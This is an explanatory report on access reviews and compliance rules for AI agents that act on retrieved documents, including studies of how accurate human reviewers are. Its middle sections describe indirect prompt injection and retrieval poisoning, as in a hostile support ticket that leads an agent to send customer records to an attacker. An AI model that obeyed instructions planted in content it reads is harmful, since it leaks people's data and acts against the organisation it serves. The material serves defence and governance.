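# Access reviews and permission audits for AI agents that act on retrieved documents

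## What an access review checks and how an agent uses retrieved documents

In an access review, also called access certification or recertification, a responsible person periodically confirms or revokes each permission that a person or program holds on an organisation's computer systems. Organisations run these reviews because permissions accumulate. For example, an accountant who moves to the sales team may still be able to post to the ledger, and a contractor's login may still work after the contractor leaves. Auditors want evidence that someone checks for such outdated permissions, so a review ends with a record that names the reviewer.

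AI agents now hold permissions of the same kind. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a program that looks up a customer or sends an email. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes how agents reach these resources through access controls that organisations designed for people and conventional services. A conventional service uses its permissions as its code prescribes, so its behaviour usually changes only when somebody changes the code. An agent's next action also depends on the emails, web pages and files it has just read, many of them written by strangers. Its behaviour can therefore change overnight while its permissions stay as the reviewer approved them, so the approval may no longer be sound.

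### The review, step by step

An access review checks entitlements, each of which is one permission that one account holds. If the support team's account can read customer records and send email, it holds two entitlements. *Optimizing Access Recertifications* (Gupta, 2025) describes a review cycle with five stages: an administrator sets the scope, reviewers approve or reject each entitlement, the organisation removes the rejected ones, somebody documents the results, and the staff in charge use what they learned to plan the next round.

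An administrator sets the scope of a review by choosing which systems and kinds of account to include, and software then lists the entitlements within that scope. Microsoft's tool for reviewing privileged roles in its cloud makes this list when the review opens, so permissions added later aren't reviewed until the next cycle. Gupta suggests reviewing high-risk access quarterly and low-risk access yearly.

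Line managers are a natural choice of reviewer because they know what their staff do all day. For a sensitive or complicated permission, Gupta prefers the permission's owner, and for an application with only a few roles, the person who runs it. But a program has no line manager. Microsoft's tool offers the options "manager" and "review yourself" only for human users and groups, and an administrator who wants to review machine accounts has to name a reviewer.

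The reviewer keeps, modifies or revokes each entitlement on the list. A good review screen shows when and why the holder asked for the permission, whether the account has used it lately and whether colleagues in the same job have it too. Without this context, and with hundreds of rows to get through, reviewers tend to approve everything, which practitioners call rubber-stamping. Microsoft's software can also recommend approval for users who signed in during the last 30 days and denial for those who did not. This is a sensible hint for someone who changed jobs, but an agent that works every day would always get a recommendation to approve, whatever it had been doing.

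An access review also needs a rule for when the reviewer never answers. Microsoft's tool can leave the access unchanged, remove it, approve it or apply its own recommendation, depending on what the administrator chose beforehand. An entitlement can therefore be approved in a review without anyone having looked at it.

A decision to revoke a permission has no effect until a person or software removes the permission. Software can do this automatically within minutes of the review's close, but not always. For example, if an account gets its access to a cloud resource through a group that other systems also use, Microsoft's tool leaves the account in the group, and an administrator has to resolve the case manually.

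The review leaves a record of each entitlement, the decision, who made it and when, and sometimes a reason. Gupta considers this record-keeping stage the most important for audits, since auditors like to check that removals happened on time and that the paperwork exists. The record is about permissions, and the only evidence of behaviour a reviewer is likely to have seen is a date of last use.

Access reviews cover programs as well as people. Programs sign in through service accounts, and *Security and Privacy Controls*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, lists these among the account types that an organisation has to manage and review. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), non-human accounts far outnumber people and often go unreviewed, such as a service account that a project created to read a customer database and then forgot. It recommends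 reviewing these accounts on the same cycle as staff accounts. Microsoft requires agents to have a sponsor, a business representative who is responsible for the agent's purpose and access reviews but has no technical administrator rights over it.

Reviewers base each decision on the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

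Few organisations come close to least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a survey of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Agents complicate the problem because they choose their own tools. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than the task required in over 30% of cases. A review that removes excess privilege is useful, but least privilege only limits how much an account may do, and an account that meets the standard can still be misused.

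### How an agent works through a task

A customer-support agent might have three entitlements, which let it read support tickets, read customer records and send email. It needs all three for its job, so a reviewer would have no reason to remove any of them.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, set out the loop on which such agents run. A user supplies a task. Software assembles a text, the context, which holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the task, and a history of what has happened so far. From this text the model produces either a decision to stop or a tool call, which is a request to a program outside the model, such as reading one customer's record. That program runs and returns a result. The software appends the call and the result to the context, and the model goes again. In slightly simplified notation, with $c_{k-1}$ for the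 context before round $k$, $a_k$ for the action and $y_k$ for the result,

$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_{k-1}), \qquad c_k = c_{k-1} \oplus (a_k, y_k),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each possible action and $\oplus$ means appending. When the model chooses to stop, it writes its final answer from what has accumulated.

The result of each step becomes part of the input to every later decision. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the sequence of steps on one task, with their inputs and outputs, the execution path. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths because the model's output is partly random. The enforcement point, a component between the model and the tools, applies permissions by allowing or blocking each tool call according to the entitlements of the agent's account.

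Documents get into the agent's context in two ways. The agent may open a specific document, such as the ticket it has to answer, or it may search a retrieval store. A retrieval store is a collection of documents from which the system selects text to add to the context. The support agent might search old tickets for cases like the new one.

A search for exact words would miss an old ticket about a double charge when the new customer complains of paying twice, so many systems search by similarity of meaning. Software first cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model, a neural network that engineers train for this purpose, turns each passage into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that passages on related subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. At search time the embedding model $E$ does the same to the query $q$, and the system scores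 each passage $d$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert \, \lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The few passages with the highest scores go into the context.

This formula does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true. A passage scores well because it is about the same thing as the query. Developers can add filters, for instance to hide documents that the current user may not read, but such filters don't restrict who can write to the store. Often, anyone who can fill in a web form can add to a ticket queue. The agent's access review covers its permission to read tickets but not the public's ability to write them.

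### Why outside text can act as an instruction

The model receives the context as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This sequence contains the developer's instructions, the task and the stranger's ticket, and the model only predicts what comes next in it.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine cannot confuse them. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, uses an earlier example, a telephone network that carried control signals on the same line as voices, so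 callers could whistle commands to the switch. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, but a language model has no separate channel for commands.

Developers can make trouble less likely by putting markers around outside text to label it as data, and by training models to prioritize the developer's and the user's instructions. But the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model more likely to follow that priority without guaranteeing it. David C thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete fix. He prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is inherently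 confusable and that designers have to plan for what happens when it is confused.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them even though its user did not give them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic description in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model, but they showed that an outsider with no access to the system could put text on a web page or in an email and wait for the system to fetch it. They tested this on Bing's GPT-4-based chat service, code-completion tools and applications they had built for the purpose. In one case, text that human visitors to a web page could not see steered the model. Planted text could also be a short instruction to fetch a longer text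 from elsewhere, so somebody who inspected the first document would find very little.

These were single demonstrations, which showed that the route exists but not how often it succeeds. Success rates had to come from later experiments. Greshake and colleagues expected the systems at risk to include assistants that, much like the support agent, read email, have access to personal data and can send email.

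Wen and colleagues distinguish injections that change which tools the agent calls from those that change the arguments, such as sending the usual kind of email to an unusual address. Their formal definition compares a clean run with a run in which one tool result contains injected text, and counts an injection whenever the actions or observations differ. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because the injected result is itself a different observation and two clean runs can differ by chance. Their account of why injections persist is more useful. Because the agent loop adds every result to the context, an injected instruction stays there for the rest of the task, and the model processes it again in each round. In four-round tasks without a defence, an injection that arrived in the first round succeeded about four times as often as one that arrived in the second.

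Retrieval poisoning means planting or altering documents in a retrieval store so that the system answers or acts as the attacker wants. The document has to score high enough on the targeted queries to be retrieved, and then it has to move the model towards the result the attacker wants. It may do so with instructions, which makes the attack an indirect prompt injection as well, but a plain false statement can be enough. Suppose somebody files several tickets that present an invented refund rule as settled practice. The support agent looks for similar cases, finds these because they are about refunds, and quotes the rule to the next customer. A filter that looks for instructions in documents would miss these tickets because they contain none.

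### The same three entitlements, before and after a hostile ticket

Kaptein and colleagues use a case much like that of the support agent, in which a customer-service agent retrieves a ticket with injected instructions and discloses account data. An ordinary run and a hostile one might look like this for the three entitlements.

| Entitlement | Ordinary ticket | Hostile ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | The agent opens a complaint about an invoice | The agent opens a complaint that also contains instructions |
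| Read customer records | It opens the record of the customer who wrote | It opens the records of other customers |
| Send email | It sends that customer a corrected invoice | It sends the records to an address that the attacker controls |

The enforcement point allows every tool call in the right-hand column because the account holds the required entitlement. A reviewer who repeated the access review that evening would find the same three rows and would be right to approve them.

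A database read followed by an email to an outsider may leak data, even though each action is harmless on its own. According to Kaptein and colleagues, ordinary access control decides by the account and the type of action and ignores earlier steps. Their paper comes partly from a company, Kyvvu, and reports no experiments, but this point follows from how such checks work.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the conditions for releasing information to a program from control over what happens to it afterwards. Their example was a tax adviser who receives somebody's income figures and should not pass them on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Few computer systems at the time could enforce that restriction, and their mechanisms were incomplete. The support agent's permission to read customer records is a condition for release and does not restrict what the agent does with them afterwards.

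The reviewer approved permissions that were too broad. If the agent could open only the record of the customer who filed the ticket, and write only to that customer, it would not have leaked anyone else's data. Even with these narrower permissions, the hostile ticket could still have changed what the agent told the customer, for instance by getting it to promise a refund.

### Three different questions

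People may mean any of three things when they say an agent has passed its access review, and the support agent example shows why it is useful to distinguish them.

An access review checks whether an agent's permissions are correct, meaning that each entitlement fits the agent's job and an accountable person has approved it. Reviews are a reasonable way to check this, provided reviewers don't just rubber-stamp the permissions. The support agent's permissions were correct both before and after the hostile ticket arrived.

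The most an agent could do is its permitted set, meaning all the actions and sequences of actions that its permissions allow. The support agent's permitted set includes emailing the whole customer database to a stranger, one record at a time, which is not obvious from the three sensible-looking rows. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that permissions can each look innocuous while their combination carries a risk that a permission-by-permission review misses. For example, an agent may have no right to read sensitive data but have the authority to approve somebody else's access to it. The permitted set can also grow without any change to the agent's code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments, and recommends a fresh approval whenever the tools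 change. It is prudent for designers to plan for the whole permitted set. David C advises assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has.

An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the task and every document in its context, and a new ticket may enter that context a minute after the reviewer signs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes that organisations register much more than an agent's entitlements, including the model, the memory stores and the retrieval sources. Even this fuller record would stay the same when a hostile ticket arrives, because the ticket queue is already a registered source. To learn how the agent responds to such a ticket, somebody has to test it on hostile documents or monitor it while it runs. Testing measures how often a behaviour occurs under the conditions the testers tried, and monitoring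 covers only the runs that have taken place.

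## What standards and regulators ask a reviewer to confirm

Most organisations run access reviews because a standard, a regulator or an auditor requires them. The meaning of a reviewer's signature therefore depends on the wording of these rules and the evidence an auditor accepts. The best-known rules were written mainly to cover access by people and conventional software, so organisations that deploy agents have to work out for themselves how the rules apply to them.

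### Payment card rules

Card companies require organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025), a self-assessment questionnaire, lists each requirement next to the tests used to check it. If the support agent could see card numbers, its account would fall under these rules.

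The standard has separate requirements for people's accounts and programs' accounts. Under requirement 7.2.4, an organisation must review user accounts at least once every six months and check that access still suits each person's job function. Under requirement 7.2.5.1, which covers application and system accounts, the organisation chooses its own review frequency and justifies it in a written risk analysis. The reviewer checks that the access "remains appropriate for the function being performed". Under both requirements, someone must correct inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that access remains appropriate. Both have been mandatory since 31 March 2025.

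An agent with its own service account belongs under 7.2.5.1, but many agents don't have one. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, describes people giving their own logins to agents as a common pattern. The list of accounts would then show only the employee, so a manager reviewing that account under 7.2.4 would confirm that the employee needs the access and might not know that an agent also uses it.

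Even if the support agent has its own account, "the function being performed" could mean either the job the organisation gave it, such as answering tickets, or what it is actually doing. The difference hardly matters for a conventional service, but it matters for an agent. After the hostile ticket, the support agent's access is still appropriate for its job of answering tickets, but it is actually sending customer records to a stranger, and no access would be appropriate for that.

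The Council almost certainly means the assigned job. An assessor tests this requirement by reading the policies, the risk analysis and the documented results of earlier reviews, and by interviewing the staff responsible. None of these steps involves looking at what the account did. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 7.2.5.1*, a third-party summary, likewise describes the objective as management verifying that privilege assignments are correct. An organisation could adopt the stricter reading and have reviewers check the agent's activity since the last review. The signature would then also cover the agent's past behaviour, but not anything it did after the review.

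A different chapter of PCI DSS requires organisations to use automated tools at least once a day to review the logs of every system that handles card data. Each log entry must record who acted, what happened and when, whether it succeeded, where it originated and which data or system it affected. An analyst could notice from these entries that the support agent had opened far more customer records than usual, but might struggle to find the cause, because the required fields don't include the text of the ticket that triggered the activity. Requirement 7.2.5.1 doesn't oblige the access reviewer to read the logs, so a manager could approve the agent's access while a colleague was investigating what the agent had done with it.

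The PCI Security Standards Council has also published *AI Principles*, guidance that adds no new requirements. It warns that an AI system may give different output for identical input, and that its behaviour can drift as it processes more input, some of it malicious. The Council therefore recommends validating AI systems before and throughout deployment, and refers readers to the PCI DSS chapters on software development and security testing. It cites the access chapter only for least privilege and need to know. Under this guidance, then, an access review does not establish whether an agent still works as expected.

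The Council also recommends that logs include, where possible, enough of the prompts and the system's reasoning for an auditor to follow, which would help the analyst find the hostile ticket. It considers AI systems unsuitable for roles that require formal acceptance of responsibility, including management approvals, so an AI system may recommend what to do with each entitlement, but a person has to sign.

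### Federal controls, audits and certificates

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, applies to US federal agencies, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 holds executives of US-listed companies responsible for the controls behind their financial statements. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and organisations can obtain a certificate that they meet it.

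| Rules | What someone confirms about access | Monitoring that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Accounts follow the organisation's account rules, and each privilege is still necessary | The organisation monitors how accounts are used and watches its systems for attacks |
| SOC 2 | Access roles and rules are still appropriate | The company watches its systems for anomalies that suggest malicious acts or errors |
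| Sarbanes-Oxley | Controls over financial reporting are effective, and access reviews are usually among them | The Act leaves the choice of controls to the company |
| ISO 27001 | Access rights follow the organisation's own access policy | The organisation watches networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour |

NIST gives reviewers some room for judgement. STIGViewer's online copy of *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* includes a control under which organisations periodically review privileges to "validate the need" for them. NIST explains that the need may change with an organisation's mission, its technology or the threats it faces. A reviewer who has read about prompt injection could reasonably count it as a new threat and ask whether the support agent needs to email arbitrary addresses. That question is useful, but its answer doesn't depend on whether the queue contains a hostile ticket.

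The control that contains the periodic account review also requires organisations to monitor the use of accounts, as STIGViewer shows. The catalogue's separate control for continuous monitoring chiefly concerns whether an organisation's security controls still work, but the support agent leaked data while its permission checks worked perfectly. Another control covers watching for attacks, and NIST includes monitoring accounts for atypical use only in its baseline for high-impact systems.

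A SOC 2 report describes either the design of a company's controls on one date or how they operated over a period, often six months or a year. For access reviews, the accountant typically checks a sample for evidence that the reviews took place on schedule and that someone removed the access reviewers rejected. Periodic review is only a "point of focus" in the criteria, an example of how a company might meet a criterion. Monitoring for anomalies is itself a criterion, so it has a higher formal status than periodic review.

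Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and at larger companies an outside auditor also gives an opinion on them. The law doesn't mention access reviews, but companies include them among these controls because, for example, an employee who can both create a supplier and approve its payments could invent a supplier and approve payments to it.

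AS 2201, an auditing standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, poses a bigger difficulty for agents. It lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if that control has not changed and the company has sound controls over program changes, access and computer operations. This is reasonable for a conventional program that matches invoices to orders, since unchanged code treats the same invoice the same way. An agent doing the matching could meet all these conditions and still behave differently because a supplier had put new text in an invoice. An auditor might well decide that this shortcut is not meant for agents. An auditor who did use it would be inferring the agent's behaviour from records of code and permissions.

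Under ISO 27001, a reviewer compares access with the organisation's own policy, so the check is only as demanding as that policy. The policy can require that a review of an agent include tests on hostile documents. Monitoring for anomalous behaviour became a separate control only in the 2022 edition, and an organisation may leave out a listed control if it justifies the omission.

### NIST's unfinished guidance on agents

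NIST has two projects that may eventually give reviewers guidance on agents. One adapts SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls tailored to a particular situation. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned five reports, the last on agents. It intended to publish drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

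Progress looks slow, and reviewers have no agent overlay to work from. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". At that point the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, and its newest document was the January outline.

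The January outline covers only predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications, but it suggests what an agent overlay could contain. Its least-privilege text refers to the minimum access that users, services, models and pipelines need for a system's "assigned functions", a clearer phrase than the payment standard's. NIST also lists controls that prevent data from leaving the organisation, record where components and data came from, and restrict inputs to trusted sources. These would address the hostile ticket more directly than an access review does. But a support agent has to accept tickets from strangers, so it could hardly take input from trusted sources alone.

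The other project belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They also asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", whether authorisation policies could change with an agent's context, and which controls prevent indirect prompt injection or limit its effects. So NIST still treats least privilege for agents as an open problem, although PCI DSS already requires organisations to apply it to every program's account.

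Booth and colleagues left retrieval-augmented generation (adding text from a retrieval store to a model's context) out of the project's scope. The architectures they include still fetch context from other resources, and Booth and colleagues want to track where input data came from to inform decisions about an agent's actions. The support agent's reading of a new ticket would presumably be in scope, but its search through old tickets might not be. That would be an unfortunate gap, because retrieval poisoning works through that kind of search.

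The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk scheduled for November. The centre has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it accepts further comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has not yet published the practice guide it wants to produce.

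In their post, which draws on the same comments, the identity specialists warn that if an agent keeps asking for access, its user gets into the habit of clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving. This consent fatigue resembles the rubber-stamping of access reviews, except that it happens many times a day.

### Banks and brokers

Banks use a separate discipline, model risk management, to check whether quantitative models work. In April 2026 three US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). A bank that follows the guidance generally validates a model before first using it, compares its output with real outcomes, and keeps monitoring whether it performs as expected when clients, data or markets change. Experts who are independent enough to be objective challenge the results. These checks come much closer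 to testing behaviour than an access review does.

However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should choose suitable controls for these systems through their general risk management. The exclusion matters less in practice than it sounds, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, although regulators may still act against unsafe or unlawful practices. A bank may validate its agents in the same way as those models, but the regulators have not yet described adequate validation for an agent.

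OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which one of the three regulators announced the guidance, says the agencies plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, still described the request as planned.

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warns more specifically in *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The word "intended" fits the hostile ticket, where the support agent stayed within the actual authority its permissions gave it but did something that nobody at the company intended. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access and data handling, how to track its actions and decisions, and where a person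 should oversee it.

These suggestions create no new duties. FINRA's rules already require a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, whatever technology it uses. In a follow-up, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert observes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A brokerage firm that relied on access reviews alone to supervise an agent would have trouble calling its system reasonably designed, though FINRA has not said so.

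### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties that concern behaviour only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding their output or stopping them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to competent people, monitor operation according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

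Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that they control it. A company doesn't control what strangers write in its ticket queue, so this duty would give little protection against a hostile ticket. Article 15 applies more directly, because it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or output by exploiting weaknesses.

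An ordinary customer-support agent would usually fall outside the high-risk class, and these duties don't yet apply even to systems inside it. According to the National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### A cloud provider's advice

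Regulators are still asking questions, but cloud providers have begun to tell customers how to review agents. *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends combining automated analysis with periodic reviews by people. Software continually checks for permissions that are too broad or unused, and it alerts the security team as soon as anyone changes an agent's permissions. People make the judgments that software can't, such as whether an agent will need an unused permission for upcoming work. AWS advises recording a sign-off for each review cycle and reviewing agents more often if they have broad permissions or write access to production data. It lists reviewing permissions only once a year and reviewing all agents on the same schedule as common mistakes.

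This is good advice for preventing permissions from accumulating, which is AWS's aim, but it would do little about the hostile ticket. Nobody changed the support agent's permissions, so there would be no alert. The agent used all three permissions, so the analysis of unused access would find nothing to remove, and the leak would even count as evidence that the agent needs them. AWS also includes findings from GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, which might detect unusual activity, but its advice on reviews doesn't mention the content that agents retrieve.

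## How accurate access reviews are, and how organisations review agents

The rules and the cloud providers' advice depend on reviewers being able to tell needed permissions from excessive ones. A few studies have tested how well reviewers do this for staff accounts. The same managers and system owners may now have to review agents, so these results are a reasonable guide to how accurately they will do it. The results probably overstate that accuracy, because a manager usually knows more about an employee than about a piece of software.

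### Why reviews are difficult

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and found problems with scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, explain how such problems arise. A large organisation may have hundreds of reviewers and more than a hundred thousand entitlements. Many permissions have obscure names, so reviewers guess and tend to keep the permission. Managers don't regard reviewing as their real job, and some don't take part. Some companies need only one review a year but hold one every quarter in case a review fails for lack of participation, which adds to everyone's workload. An entitlement that looks wrong may be right, for instance because its holder is covering for a colleague on leave.

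Requiring reviewers to give reasons doesn't always help. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a review that required a written note for each entitlement, in which a reviewer typed question marks into every note to get past the check.

Jaferian and colleagues concluded that reviewers need to know about the users, their jobs, their current access and the history of the access policy. They designed a review screen, AuthzMap, with these needs in mind and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made participants more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

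### One company's quarterly review

Groll (2025) points out in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* that the security benefit of a review depends heavily on how carefully people carry it out, and a careless review can create a false sense of security. The thesis reprints a case study by Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021), *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, that tried to find careless decisions after reviewers had made them. The data came from a quarterly review at a European organisation with more than 15,000 employees.

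In that review, 855 people had to decide on 71,464 entitlements, or about 84 each. They kept 67,116 (93.9%), revoked 887 (1.2%), and never decided on the remaining 3,461 (4.8%).

Even careful reviewers could have had a revocation rate of 1.2%. Groll and colleagues expected most of the entitlements to be correct, and earlier quarterly reviews may already have removed many of the incorrect ones. Schira (2018) notes in *Rethinking User Access Certifications* that a very low removal rate could mean either extremely good controls or tired reviewers. Distinguishing between the two requires checking individual decisions.

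Groll and colleagues did this with machine learning. For each reviewer they trained a model on that person's decisions, using attributes of the employee and the permission, such as job title. The model could then predict how this reviewer would have decided on somebody else's entitlements. At first the models approved nearly everything, because nearly all the decisions they had learned from were approvals and many models were voting on departments and applications unlike any in their data. The researchers therefore gave more weight to models with experience of similar cases. For an approval $d$, they calculated

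$$q_d = \frac{\sum_{b \in B_d^{+}} e_{d,b}}{\sum_{b \in B} e_{d,b}},$$

where $B$ is the set of models for all the other reviewers, $B_d^{+}$ contains those that would also approve, and $e_{d,b}$ measures the experience of model $b$ with similar cases. A low $q_d$ means that experienced colleagues would probably have revoked the entitlement.

The researchers tried this on one large application, where reviewers had approved 34,744 entitlements. With a threshold of 0.6, the method flagged 33 approvals, and experts from the companies involved confirmed that 30 of them were wrong. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too hastily. Four of the flagged approvals were for two employees who had left the company the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their other permissions for removal, but a system administrator who had not heard about it approved these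 four.

The 30 errors are a minimum. Groll and colleagues chose a strict threshold to keep the list short enough for workshops with the experts, and they did not report checking the approvals that the method left unflagged. The models also learned from the reviewers' own decisions, so a mistake that most reviewers made would look normal. The method would be hard to apply to the support agent, because a company with only one such agent has few comparable cases to learn from.

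### How many entitlements are excessive?

Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists in Germany, each with at least five years' experience, to estimate what share of entitlements is excessive in medium-sized and large organisations. Their estimates averaged 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

Suppose 228 of 1,000 entitlements are excessive and reviewers revoke 12, matching the company's 1.2% revocation rate. Even if all 12 were excessive, 216 of the remaining 988 would still be excessive, so the excessive share would fall only from 22.8% to 21.9%. If some of the 12 were needed, more than 216 excessive entitlements would remain.

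However, the 1.2% is a count from one company's review, while the 22.8% is an average of ten people's estimates about organisations in general. Six of the ten were consultants, who may see an unusually high share of badly run systems because companies with problems hire them. Baumer and colleagues write that reviewers revoked 1.2% "instead of the expected one-fifth". The gap is large enough to be worrying, but it is not a measured error rate, because nobody measured how many entitlements were excessive at that company.

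### An experiment with known answers

Measuring a review's accuracy requires knowing the right decision for each entitlement, and companies rarely know it. Baumer and colleagues therefore invented a marketing department and asked 102 students, most of them studying business informatics or IT security, to act as its head. A short document described what each team did and needed, such as a Photoshop licence for the graphic designers. Every student judged the same 160 entitlements, 80 needed and 80 excessive.

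The researchers scored the permissions that the staff would have after the review. Let $n$ be the number of needed entitlements that staff still hold, $e$ the number of excessive ones they still hold, $m$ the number of needed ones they have lost, and $u$ the number of permissions they neither need nor hold. Then

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{e}{n+e}, \qquad \text{FOR} = \frac{m}{m+u}, \qquad \text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{n+m} + \frac{u}{u+e}\right).$$

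The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of unneeded permissions among those that staff hold. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of needed permissions among those they don't hold. Balanced accuracy (BA) is the average of the share of needed permissions that staff hold and the share of unneeded permissions that they don't hold.

The fictional department started with $n = 80$, $e = 80$, $m = 0$ and $u = 232$. Its balanced accuracy was 87.2% even though half of all entitlements were excessive, because the formula counts the 232 permissions that nobody needed or held as correct. A small rise in balanced accuracy can therefore represent a large improvement.

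On average, the students reduced the excessive share from 50% to 21.6% and raised balanced accuracy from 87.2% to 91.2%. The false omission rate rose from zero to only 2.9%, but the same 232 permissions keep that figure low. Judging by their average scores, the students left about 19 of the 80 excessive entitlements in place and wrongly removed about 9 of the 80 needed ones. This is much better than approving everything, but it is far from reliable, given that the students had all the necessary information.

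The researchers also tested whether reviewers were influenced when the review software selected an answer in advance. They divided the students into three groups of 34.

| Answer selected in advance | Average time | Entitlements removed, on average | Excessive share of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 67.5 | 21.0% |
| Approve | 19 minutes | 66.1 | 20.8% |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 77.2 | 22.9% |

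Students with a preselected answer took less time on average. Preselecting "remove" led to more removals, but too many were mistakes for accuracy to improve. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Baumer and colleagues then regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was right. Where it was right, 17.8% of the remaining entitlements were excessive, compared with 23.8% where it was wrong. Good recommendations would therefore help somewhat, but reviewers would still make many mistakes. Two of the four authors work for Nexis, whose review software the students used, but the finding that a simple preselection did not improve accuracy does little to promote that software.

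The students spent 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per entitlement. Those who took longer were not reliably more accurate. But the six who finished within six minutes had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%, lower than the 87.2% they would have scored by approving everything. One student approved everything, and another rejected everything. An organisation could ask for a second opinion on suspiciously quick reviews, as Baumer and colleagues suggest, although a fast reviewer may sometimes be right.

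Students approved 56% of the entitlements when only half were needed. Managers have stronger reasons to approve than students do. If a manager removes a permission that an employee needs, the employee soon notices and the manager alone takes the blame. A wrong approval may go unnoticed for years, and the manager shares responsibility for it with everyone who approved it in earlier reviews.

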